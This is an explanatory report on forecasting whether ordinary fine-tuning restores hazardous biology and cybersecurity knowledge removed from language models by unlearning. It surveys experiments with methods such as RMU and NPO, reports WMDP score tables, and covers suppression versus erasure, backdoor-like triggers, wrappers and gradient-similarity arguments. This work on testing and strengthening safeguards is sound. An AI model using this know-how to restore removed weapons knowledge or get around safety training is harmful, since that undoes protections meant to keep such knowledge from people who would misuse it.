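# Forecasting which ordinary training will bring back a capability removed from an AI model

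## What it means to remove a capability and to forecast its return

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes try to remove a dangerous capability from a model before other people use it, usually knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Part of the capability can return when someone later trains the model on harmless text for an ordinary purpose, even though nobody wanted it back. A forecaster tries to estimate, before that training, whether a particular dataset will bring back the capability removed from a particular model.

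In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download, on multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons. It scored 83.2%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They then applied a standard removal method, as a developer might, and the score fell to 44.1%. Next, as a customer might, they trained the altered model on a mixture of ordinary instructions and answers from which they had removed the life-science material. The score rose to 78.3%. The same training raised the original model's score only from 83.2% to 84.0%.

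### How training changes a model

Given a piece of text, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine the calculation. Hazardous and general knowledge share the same weights, which is the main reason removing a capability is hard.

Training changes the weights through a long series of gradient steps. At each step the training program runs the model on a small batch of text, computes a number (the loss) that is high when the model predicted the text badly, and works out for every weight which direction of change would lower that number. It then moves all the weights slightly that way. In the simplest form,

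θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss on the batch, ∇L for its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Nothing in this formula refers to the removed capability. The step lowers the loss on the batch in hand, and whatever it does to the model's knowledge of virology is a side effect.

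Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens each. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, selected body of text. In the Qwen3.5 case, fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, at half a million per step, undid most of the removal in about 500 steps.

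Many customers use low-rank adapters (LoRA), freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter trains two thin tables that hold about 131,000 numbers in total. The product of these two tables is the correction. The training recipe includes the choice between training every weight and training only an adapter, along with the learning rate, the number of steps and the order of the data.

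### Removal, suppression and erasure

Capability removal is any deliberate step meant to leave a model unable to do something. The most common method is unlearning, in which the developer further trains or edits a model that has already learned the material. The developer supplies a forget set of examples the model should lose and a retain set of examples on which it should perform as well as before. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the unlearning method that Jin and colleagues used on Qwen3.5. RMU pushes the model's internal activations away from their original values on hazardous text and keeps them close to those values on harmless text.

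Developers can also filter the pretraining data so that the model never trains on the material. O'Brien and colleagues did this with a list of keywords, and their strictest filter discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a newer method, Jin and colleagues added removable modules, which are extra blocks of weights, to a finished model. They then used further training to move the hazardous knowledge into these modules and removed them before delivering the model.

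Removing a capability can mean suppressing it, which blocks the use of knowledge still stored in the weights, or erasing it, which leaves nothing to restore. On the day of the removal, the two can look the same from outside. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) set the goal that, after unlearning, a system should neither exhibit nor retain the knowledge. An evaluator can check what a model exhibits in an afternoon, but it is much harder to establish what the model retains. Li and colleagues tried to do this by training linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals) to pick out the right answers inside their unlearned models. The probes did barely better than chance, which led them to conclude that their method did more than hide the knowledge. But the failure of a simple probe is weak evidence of erasure, because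 Li and colleagues also reported that their method does not stop a user of open weights from teaching the model the material again, and the Qwen3.5 result shows that ordinary instructions can be enough.

Barez and colleagues argue that a model that has truly lost a piece of hazardous knowledge may still reconstruct it from harmless knowledge the developer left in place. Even completely erasing the forget set would therefore not guarantee that the capability stays away.

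The cleanest way to find out what a removal left behind is to compare the altered model with a retain-only model, which is trained without the forget set from the start. Both models then receive the same later training. Any gain in the retain-only model comes from learning the new data from scratch or from applying general knowledge. If the altered model gains more, the difference must come from something the removal left in its weights.

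### What the tests measure

Two tests dominate the research. The Qwen3.5 case used WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues built it at a cost of more than $200,000, and academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the writers chose knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as its precursors and components. Li and colleagues also held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Their models scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some reassurance that scores on the proxy reflect dangerous knowledge.

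A score in the forties on the biology part need not reflect any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, which is higher than the 44.1% Qwen3.5 scored after RMU. They made two stricter versions of the test. One keeps only the 868 questions that three other models failed to guess from the answer options alone. The other never shows the model the options together. Instead, the evaluator presents each answer separately and compares the probabilities the model gives them.

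A high score also does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Li and colleagues point out that a model may contain the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. How much a model helps a person is a separate question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading language models of mid-2025, which did very well on biology benchmarks. Few people completed the core sequence in either group, with 4 of 77 succeeding with models (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did tend to get further through the intermediate steps.

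In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The laboratory result is also dated, since the models of late 2026 are far stronger than those in the trial. For a forecaster, a rise in WMDP score is evidence that knowledge has returned, but it doesn't show how much practical danger has returned with it.

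*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses fictional authors instead of hazardous subjects. GPT-4 invented 200 of them, each described in 20 questions and answers, and models are fine-tuned on the result. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set covers the rest. Because the authors do not exist, a model can have learned about them only from this dataset. Making a retain-only model therefore takes little compute, since it only requires fine-tuning a fresh copy on the retain set. *TOFU* treats that copy as the gold standard and tests statistically whether an unlearned model differs from it. By 2025 TOFU had become the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025).

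TOFU provides this control, but its four thousand short answers, learned in one brief fine-tuning run, are a poor substitute for virology, which a model learns from many documents and which overlaps with the rest of biology. WMDP covers a realistic subject, but a proper retain-only model would require a second pretraining run without the hazardous text. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained come closest to one, though even a strict filter may let some material through.

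### The forecast

Benign training is training done after the removal, for an ordinary purpose, on data that contains none of the removed material. Regrowth is how much the removed capability rises after later training, measured from its level just after removal. In the Qwen3.5 case, regrowth was 34.2 points.

A forecast of regrowth needs three inputs: the altered model, a candidate dataset and a training recipe. Its output is the probability that the capability passes a stated threshold within a stated amount of training:

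P( S(θ_t) ≥ c for some t ≤ T, given θ_0, D and R )

Here θ_0 is the weights of the altered model, D the dataset and R the recipe. θ_t is the weights after t tokens of training, S the score on the chosen test, c the threshold and T the training budget. Nobody could show a forecast to be wrong if it didn't specify c and T. With a budget of 250 million tokens, the Qwen3.5 run counts as a return if the threshold is 60%, but not if it is 80%. The forecast is a probability partly because the random order of the data can change the outcome, but mostly because the forecaster does not know enough to be certain. Judging a forecaster's probabilities takes many runs, because one run shows only whether the capability returned.

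A threshold can also be relative to the size of the original removal. Jin and colleagues define the kept share as

kept share = (W_B − W_T) / (W_B − W_0)

where W_B is the score of the original model, W_0 the score just after removal and W_T the score after the later training. For Qwen3.5 this gives 4.9 divided by 39.1, so about an eighth of the removal survived. A developer might ask for the probability that the kept share drops below one half. Where to draw the line is a judgement about danger, and the mathematics does not supply it.

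The probability depends on both the model and the dataset. Jin and colleagues used the same data to fine-tune two versions of Google's Gemma 4, each made with a different unlearning method. The versions scored 28.6% and 29.2% on the biology questions before fine-tuning, and 77.4% and 60.8% after it, so neither the dataset nor the starting score alone determined the result. The choice of data also mattered when Li and colleagues developed their unlearning method. They collected biology texts as a retain set but used general Wikipedia articles instead, because training on text too close to the forget set risked teaching the model what it was supposed to lose.

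A forecast has to consider the model and the training data together. A ranking of models by fragility can show a developer which models could easily regain a removed capability, but not which customer's data would restore it. A ranking of datasets alone might place a biology textbook above a cookery book for every model, even one with no capability left to restore.

### Three things that pass for regrowth

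A score can rise after fine-tuning because the model learned hazardous material from the new data, which would happen even if it had never known the subject. Jin and colleagues guarded against this by dropping the life-science parts of their data. The original model gained only 0.8 points, which suggests that the data taught little, but that model already had most of the knowledge, so its gain doesn't show how much the same data might teach a model without it. O'Brien and colleagues came closer to the right comparison by training their filtered models on Wikipedia text, which left scores on the hazardous biology questions unchanged. In a model that had read the unfiltered data, the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful examples. Since Wikipedia taught the filtered models nothing measurable about the subject, the return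 in the other model must have drawn on what was already in its weights.

Developers train most chat models to decline dangerous requests, and ordinary fine-tuning can wear that training away. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so it hasn't regained a capability when it stops refusing. Whether an evaluator notices the difference depends on the test. Li and colleagues score WMDP by taking whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model makes most probable, so the model can't decline to answer. A refusing model can therefore score high on WMDP both before and after fine-tuning. Someone who only counts dangerous replies in conversation would see a jump after fine-tuning and could easily mistake it for the return of a removed capability.

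Scores can also rise because models get better at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on documents full of deliberately false statements about biological threats, hoping to suppress the true ones, but the filtered models' scores often went up. If the falsification worked, the documents could not have taught correct answers, and they suspect that biology-related text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the altered Qwen3.5 scored 82.4% before the instruction training and 82.0% after it, so a general gain in test-taking is a poor explanation for its 34-point rise in hazardous biology. The model may still have used shortcuts specific to the biology questions, and the stricter versions of WMDP are a better check for those.

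### Who does the later training

The developer often does the further training itself. For example, it may remove a capability from a freshly pretrained model and then train that model to follow instructions, all before release. The developer can see the weights, the data and the training recipe, and can test the model as often as it likes. It can drop a suspect dataset, repeat the removal, or leave the removal until last. Jin and colleagues take the last approach, keeping the removable modules attached throughout fine-tuning and removing them only at delivery. A wrong forecast wastes some of the developer's computing time, but the developer will test the model afterwards anyway.

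Customers of a fine-tuning service upload their own data, and the developer runs the training on its own machines. Customers can use the resulting model but never hold its weights. The developer can inspect the dataset, restrict how the model is trained, test the finished model and refuse to serve it. It can also apply unlearning again after the customer's training, a use that Li and colleagues had in mind, and reserve the unrestricted model for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. But the developer does not choose the data, and testing every model thoroughly becomes expensive when there are many customers. A cheap forecast could identify which jobs need thorough testing.

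Once the weights are public, the developer cannot see what data or recipe others use to train the model, or what results, and it cannot recall the copies. Someone who wants hazardous knowledge can train the model on hazardous text, which a forecast about harmless data does not cover. A company can also restore the capability by accident when it adapts the model to its own documents, then pass that version on without testing for the capability because it had no reason to. To anticipate such accidents, the developer has to make the forecast before release and cover datasets it has never seen. Even rare cases matter when many people train the model. If one dataset in a hundred would bring the capability back, and a hundred users each picked a dataset independently, the chance that at least one of them restored it would be 63%. Real users copy one another's datasets, which lowers that figure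 somewhat.

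## How much ordinary fine-tuning brings back

A forecast based on a particular dataset has to be more accurate than one based only on how often removed capabilities return and how far they recover. If almost every removal failed under almost any training, always predicting failure would usually be right, and a more careful method would add little.

### Nine unlearning methods, one course of training

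The Qwen3.5 figures come from the largest comparison of this kind. Jin and colleagues ran it to show the advantages of REX, their own method, which uses removable modules, but the results for the competing methods are more useful for estimating a base rate. The comparison used three models: Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Intern-S2, which was built for scientific work. Jin and colleagues applied nine existing unlearning methods to each model, once to remove biology and once to remove cybersecurity, which made 54 altered models. All three originals are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds 128 or 256 small blocks of weights and a router sends each token to eight of them.

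In 25 of the 54 altered models, unlearning cut at least one of four general test scores to less than half of the original model's, often because the model could no longer do arithmetic. Jin and colleagues classed these models as collapsed and set them aside. A developer might conceivably release the other 29.

They then trained all the weights of every model, including the three originals, on the same 250 million tokens of instruction data, with the same example order, random seed and learning rate. Any difference in final scores between altered versions of the same original must therefore come from what the removal did to the weights. The three originals served as controls. Their biology scores changed by 0.8, 1.1 and −0.1 points, so the training did not raise biology scores in general.

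Five methods passed the damage check in biology on all three models: RMU, gradient difference, negative preference optimization (NPO), SimNPO and PDU. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. NPO has the same aim, but its penalty levels off, which makes collapse less likely. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO. PDU pushes the model towards treating every next token as equally likely on the forget set, while limiting the harm to the retain set. The table gives each model's WMDP biology score before and after the instruction training, with the kept share in brackets.

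| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 (13%) | 37.4 → 82.0 (3%) | 29.2 → 60.8 (36%) |
| PDU | 47.8 → 81.8 (4%) | 54.8 → 82.7 (2%) | 69.4 → 78.5 (4%) |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 → 82.2 (45%) | 66.9 → 83.0 (2%) | 28.6 → 77.4 (3%) |
| NPO | 76.4 → 76.0 (106%) | 76.9 → 77.6 (89%) | 65.0 → 67.8 (80%) |
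| SimNPO | 76.4 → 77.5 (84%) | 74.6 → 75.6 (89%) | 64.3 → 66.9 (82%) |

RMU on Qwen3.5 kept 13% of its loss after fine-tuning, the second-best result among the six altered models that had lost more than 20 points in biology. The other five kept 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 36%.

A forecast that each of those six models would return to its original score, whatever the method and the data, would have been within 5 points for five of them. The exception was RMU on Gemma 4, which ended 18 points short. For large removals of biology from models like these, a forecasting method has to do better than that crude rule.

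The score just after removal is a much worse guide. On Gemma 4, gradient difference and RMU started level and finished nearly 17 points apart. On Qwen3.5, NPO barely reduced the biology score, leaving it at 76.4%, while RMU cut it to 44.1%. Yet after the training, the NPO version scored lower than the RMU version. The same reversal happened on Intern-S2. In both cases, a developer who chose between NPO and RMU by the score just after removal would have picked the model that ended up with more hazardous biology knowledge.

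NPO and SimNPO had removed little, between 6.5 and 14.6 points, but that doesn't explain why they held up well. PDU lowered Gemma 4's score by only 9.5 points, and the training reversed nearly all of that drop. SimNPO lowered the same model's score by 14.6 points, and 82% of the drop remained. General damage is a likelier explanation. After the training, the NPO versions still scored about 4 points below the fine-tuned originals on MMLU, whereas the RMU versions came within 2 points. Jin and colleagues had also run NPO at fifty times the learning rate they used for RMU in biology. Some of the biology knowledge that didn't return may have been lost as part of this wider damage.

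Kept shares are very unreliable when the removal was tiny. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about one point. The 45% kept share for gradient difference on Qwen3.5 is mostly noise because it is calculated from a removal of 2.2 points. The amount by which NPO's kept share exceeds 100% is also mostly noise.

### Smaller returns in cybersecurity

Much less came back in cybersecurity. The RMU versions gained between 9 and 16 points, compared with 32 to 45 in biology. There was less to regain, because the originals scored only 51% to 59% on the cybersecurity questions. But the kept share, which adjusts for this, was also higher than in biology. It was between 33% and 63% for the six cybersecurity removals that exceeded 20 points.

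Using the fine-tuned original as a control noticeably changes these figures. PDU lowered Qwen3.5's cybersecurity score from 57.6% to 42.4%, and instruction training then raised it to 45.5%. The kept share as Jin and colleagues define it is therefore 12.1 / 15.2, or 80%. But the same training also lowered the original model's score by 2.3 points, to 55.3%, and the kept share counts that loss as part of the removal's effect. The gap between the two models after training was 9.8 points, or 64% of the removal.

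We can't yet conclude that cybersecurity knowledge is easier to remove for good, because Jin and colleagues removed the two kinds of knowledge quite differently. Their forget set was more than ten times as large for biology as for cybersecurity, and they unlearned biology for 2,142 steps, compared with at most 230 for cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, they also tested the model during unlearning and kept the version with the best balance between forgetting and general knowledge, which for RMU came after 46 or 92 steps. They used a higher learning rate for RMU in cybersecurity as well. Any of these differences might have affected how well the removal lasted. The later training data is a less likely explanation, because Jin and colleagues had taken only the life-science material out of it, and any security text left in should have raised the cybersecurity scores.

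In other experiments, cybersecurity performance has come back almost completely. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an older and much smaller model, from 44.6% to 27.0% on the cybersecurity questions. Training on retained data then raised it to 42.4%, compared with 43.0% for the unaltered model after the same training. On Qwen2.5-14B, RMU had lowered the score by only about 10 points, and roughly 7 of them returned.

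Gradient difference gave a very different result on Qwen2.5-14B. It lowered the cybersecurity score from 58.3% to 24.5%, and the score was only 27.5% after the later training. Meanwhile, the model's MMLU score fell from 78.8% to 69.3%. As with NPO in biology, the more durable removal came with a lasting loss of general knowledge.

### Earlier tests

The WMDP team ran an early test of this kind in 2024. They removed cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral-7B with the first version of their method, then trained the model on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off, and its score recovered. A customer with ordinary data would not train on that text, so the result is evidence about deliberate relearning but little evidence about whether the knowledge would return by accident.

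In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested training that was closer to ordinary use. They trained unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B on OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages. Some versions were made with RMU and others with LLMU, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly while keeping its behaviour on other text steady. After 1,000 steps, all eight WMDP scores for biology and cybersecurity were within 2 points of the original models' scores. They also tried to remove biology knowledge as a whole, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set, and the models again recovered fully or almost fully. In most cases, 100 steps were enough for recovery.

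These results look more dramatic than they should, because many of the unlearned models had stopped answering. Doshi and Stickland counted a missing answer as wrong, so scores could fall far below the 25% expected from guessing. The LLMU version of Zephyr scored 18.5% on hazardous biology but was right on 68.9% of the questions it answered, so it must have answered only about a quarter of the test. Its accuracy on those questions was slightly higher than the original model's, so much of its improvement after training on web text came from answering more questions. The RMU version had also lost accuracy, and was right on only 39.1% of the questions it answered.

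Doshi and Stickland did not put the original models through the same training, so they had no control for what the web text might teach. General web pages can also include some biology and computer security. Jin and colleagues fixed both problems in their biology test, and large removals still mostly failed.

### Maths problems, instructions and encyclopaedia text

Maths problems are less related to virology than web pages are. In 2026 an independent researcher trained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, each made with a different method, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The researcher trained the unaltered model on the same problems as a control. Before this training, the unaltered model scored 73.2% on hazardous biology.

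The RMU version's score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, so only 8% of the removal remained. Its MMLU score fell by 3 points during the same training, so general improvement does not explain the rise. With NPO, about half of the removal remained. The most durable removal came from training the model to output "I don't know", and that version's score rose only from 35.2% to 40.4%.

The model unlearned with gradient difference shows why a general test is needed alongside WMDP. Maths training raised its score on hazardous biology by 28 points, but it also raised its MMLU score by 30 points from the level of guessing. The unlearning had broken the model's general abilities, which the maths training then repaired.

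The researcher also read some of the text the models produced and found that the multiple-choice scores overstated the recovery. The NPO version wrote incoherently even though its score had risen. In a separate experiment, the researcher restored scores by interfering with the models' internal signals, then checked a sample of the answers that had become correct. The written reasoning supported the answer in only 40% to 47% of them. A smaller check after the maths training gave a similar result. Much of the bad reasoning was there before the scores recovered, so the unlearning had probably caused it.

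Fine-tuning on a few hundred ordinary instructions can also undo a removal, at least by one measure. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained models to forget everything except chosen subjects, such as medicine. The models almost never gave harmful answers, even to requests disguised to get around a refusal. After further training on 400 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the rate of harmful answers rose to about 40%. Sasaki and colleagues concluded that their method had suppressed the harmful capabilities without fully erasing them, and that it suits models nobody will fine-tune again.

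That figure shows the protection did not last, but some of the rise could have come from the model refusing less often. When Sasaki and colleagues trained an unaltered Llama-3.2-3B on medical instructions alone, its rate of harmful answers to one set of disguised requests rose from 18% to 60%. Testing for hazardous knowledge before and after the Alpaca training would have separated the return of that knowledge from the weakening of refusals.

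Some removals survive ordinary training. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B and then trained the altered versions on up to 500 samples of WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The RMU version scored 29.1% before this training and 31.5% after. The NPO version went from 30.0% to 60.2%, close to the original model's 64.6%. RMU therefore lasted better than NPO, the opposite of what Jin and colleagues saw in biology.

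### What might explain the differences

RMU appears in most of these experiments, so it gives the best view of how much the outcome can vary for a single method.

| Tested by | Model and subject | Later training | Original | After RMU | After training | Kept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Intern-S2, biology | Instructions | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Gemma 4, biology | Instructions | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 36% |
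| Jin and colleagues | Gemma 4, cybersecurity | Instructions | 50.8 | 26.8 | 35.7 | 63% |
| *Distance Is Not Enough* | Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | Retained data | 44.6 | 27.0 | 42.4 | 13% |
| Doshi and Stickland | Zephyr-7B, biology | Web pages | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 | 1% |
| Independent researcher | Llama-3-8B, biology | Maths problems | 73.2 | 28.1 | 69.5 | 8% |
| Tian and Zhou | Zephyr-7B, biology | Wikipedia articles | 64.6 | 29.1 | 31.5 | 93% |

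The kept share runs from 1% to 93%, and both extremes come from the same original model and the same subject. Knowing that a developer used RMU is therefore not enough for a forecast. Most of these removals largely failed, so a forecaster with no other information should expect much of the capability to return. But seven selected results from a handful of models are too few to give a reliable probability.

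The amount of training could explain why the results differ. Tian and Zhou varied the number of Wikipedia samples. Their NPO version scored 41.8% after 10 samples, 50.8% after 50, 57.4% after 100 and 60.2% after 500, so most of the return came early. Their RMU version stayed almost flat over the same range. Doshi and Stickland trained for 1,000 steps, which may have been enough to undo a removal that could withstand 500 samples. But they also used different text and a different scoring method, and nobody has run both recipes on the same altered model.

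A score can also stay low because the later training changed the model very little. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) therefore measures both how well a model learns a new task and whether the removed material stays removed. Tian and Zhou's Wikipedia test measured only the removed biology. It shows that this training did not restore the biology, but it doesn't show whether training strong enough to teach the RMU version something new would restore it.

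The learning rate could matter just as much, but Jin and colleagues used a single rate for all their instruction training, so their results cannot show the effect of a higher or lower one.

Their comparison isolates the effect of the altered model, because everything after the removal was the same, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the unlearning method, since each method had its own learning rate and strength. They made a second set of RMU models with different settings, which gives some idea of how much those settings matter. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, the two sets had kept shares within about 3 points of each other. But for biology on Gemma 4, the kept share was 36% with one set of settings and 24% with the other, and for cybersecurity on Intern-S2 it was 33% and 51%. A modest difference between two methods could therefore come entirely from their settings.

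Chance adds to the uncertainty because Jin and colleagues ran each combination only once, with one random seed. Doshi and Stickland reported that unlearning results varied a good deal between saved versions of a model even when the settings were the same. Repeating the removal and the later training several times would show how much of the spread in kept shares is due to chance.

These comparisons don't show how the content of the later data affects how much of the capability returns, because Jin and colleagues used only one data mixture and the other experimenters changed almost everything else along with the data. Researchers also disagree about whether topic or wording matters more, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that wording does.

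A fine-tuned original also can't show how much of the capability would have come back after a perfect removal. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied a much simpler kind of system, one that stores a network of facts as numerical coordinates. Its control was a retain-only model, a copy retrained without the forgotten facts. This copy also got better at those facts after the same later training, so some of the regrowth in the altered system would have happened even if the removal had left nothing behind. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues saw no such improvement in hazardous biology when they trained their filtered language models on Wikipedia text.

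The base rate also covers only part of what developers and customers do. The experiments behind it trained models to imitate existing text or worked answers. None used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward, and none tested programming or summarising separately. The maths result makes it unsafe to assume that subjects far from biology are harmless, but it comes from one dataset and one original model.

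## Why training on one subject can restore another

Training Llama-3-8B on school maths problems brought back most of the hazardous-biology score it had lost to RMU. The problems contain no virology, so they could not have supplied the missing facts. RMU had probably left the knowledge in the model's weights. To explain regrowth, we need to know how often removal leaves knowledge in place, and how training on another subject leads the model to use it again.

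### Evidence that the knowledge is still there

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of erasure. Take a fact that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine two versions of the training data that differ only in that answer. If unlearning erases the fact, nobody should be able to tell from the final weights which version the model learned from. In symbols,

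I( U(θ) ; Y ) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights after it. I stands for mutual information, which is zero when one quantity carries no information about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test. They gathered facts that can't be inferred from one another, made a model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. For example, knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model work out a stranger's, so if retraining on some birthdays brings back the others, the others must still have been in the weights.

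The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B, with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, WMDP questions chosen to avoid overlap, and the birthdays of invented people. In each run, the model was retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. Every unlearned model that had lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

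That ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original scored 70% and the unlearned model 61.6%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 81% of the original's margin over guessing.

The retraining may have taught the model the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning put substantial new information into the model. To check for this with the birthdays, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned any of them. Its best score on the remaining birthdays was 31.2%, not far above guessing. They had no such control for WMDP because every model had been pretrained on that material. They relied on heavy filtering, which cut 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity to 785.

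They also built a model that they knew still contained the facts it had unlearned. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 32%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 92%. If the test had missed the facts here, a low score elsewhere would have been little evidence of erasure. Even so, a low score can't prove erasure, because unlearning might hide each fact separately, and then retraining on some would not bring back the rest.

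Deeb and Roger retrained on facts from the forget set, so their test is not an example of benign training. It shows that training can restore facts that are not in the training data, but not how unrelated that data can be to the removed subject and still have this effect.

The newest evidence comes from a study of neurons, small units within each layer of a model that respond to particular inputs and add a fixed pattern to the signals passing through it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did the study at the AI company Anthropic, which published it in November 2026 as *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge but leave it in place.

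According to a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the researchers tested 23 unlearned models by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of the 23 had scored close to 25% on the ordinary test, which asks for the letter of the answer.

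According to the news report, knowledge was hidden in the models in two ways. Some models had acquired a trigger, so text about cybersecurity set off extra activity that scrambled the internal calculation. Shone and Dunlap likewise describe a mechanism resembling a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular kind of input. The methods that looked most successful on the lettered test worked this way.

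Other models had an output block, in which the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers and was then suppressed just before the output. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly, caused this, as did NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR. Neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times more active, or hundreds of times more active with TAR.

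A model can rank the right answer first for poor reasons, such as a shortcut in the wording, so the count of 14 may overstate how much knowledge survived. The researchers' repairs are stronger evidence. In models unlearned with two methods called K-FADE and CUT, the internal signals shifted in a single direction on cybersecurity questions. Cancelling that shift raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Cancelling one direction adds no facts about cybersecurity, so the model must have had most of those answers already. In several other cases, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some answers back. Both repairs were deliberate, though, and neither shows which ordinary data would do the same.

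### Wrappers

Jain, Kirk and colleagues suggested how ordinary data might restore a removed capability in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They used small models and artificial tasks, such as counting how often a symbol appears in a string, so they knew which capabilities each model had before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models in ways that seemed to remove a capability, and examined them by reading their internal activations and cutting out parts of the network.

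Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capability. Usually it added a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper, that made the capability seem to be gone. When they trained the model on another task for which the hidden capability was useful, the model started using it again after only a few gradient steps.

A toy calculation shows why a few steps can be enough. Let the model's score for the right answer be

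z = a × k

where k is the stored knowledge and a is a gate that lets it through. At first both equal 1. Suppression sets a to 0 and leaves k at 1, while erasure sets k to 0 and leaves a at 1. The score is zero either way. Now suppose that a harmless task uses the same gate, and that training on it raises a by 0.5. In the suppressed model the score rises to 0.5. In the erased model it stays at zero, because 1.5 × 0 is still 0. Only data that rebuilds k could bring the answer back there, and such data would have to contain the facts or something close to them.

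If this account is right, a capability returns when the new task needs whatever the wrapper is blocking. Training on other parts of biology might remove a wrapper that interfered only with virology, and maths training could remove one that interfered with reading any technical question. But a forecaster seldom knows beforehand what a wrapper blocks, and Jain and colleagues' artificial tasks were much more neatly defined than biology.

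### The first-order rule

Gradients offer a way to put a number on the effect. Write L_T for the loss on the harmless task and L_F for the loss on the removed material, and g_T and g_F for their gradients. A plain gradient step on the task changes the weights by −η g_T. The gradient g_F gives the slope of L_F in every direction, so a small change Δθ in the weights changes L_F by about g_F · Δθ. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

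ΔL_F ≈ −η g_F · g_T = −η |g_F| |g_T| cos φ

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. |g_F| and |g_T| are the lengths of the gradients, and φ is the angle between them. The cosine of φ is the gradient similarity of the two datasets. If it is positive, a step that improves the task also lowers the loss on the removed material, even though the task data contains none of it. If it is negative, the same step raises that loss.

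Suppose the gradients have lengths 2 and 1, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.05, and the learning rate is 0.01. One step lowers the loss on the removed material by 0.01 × 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.001. If these values stayed the same, 1,000 steps would lower it by 1.0.

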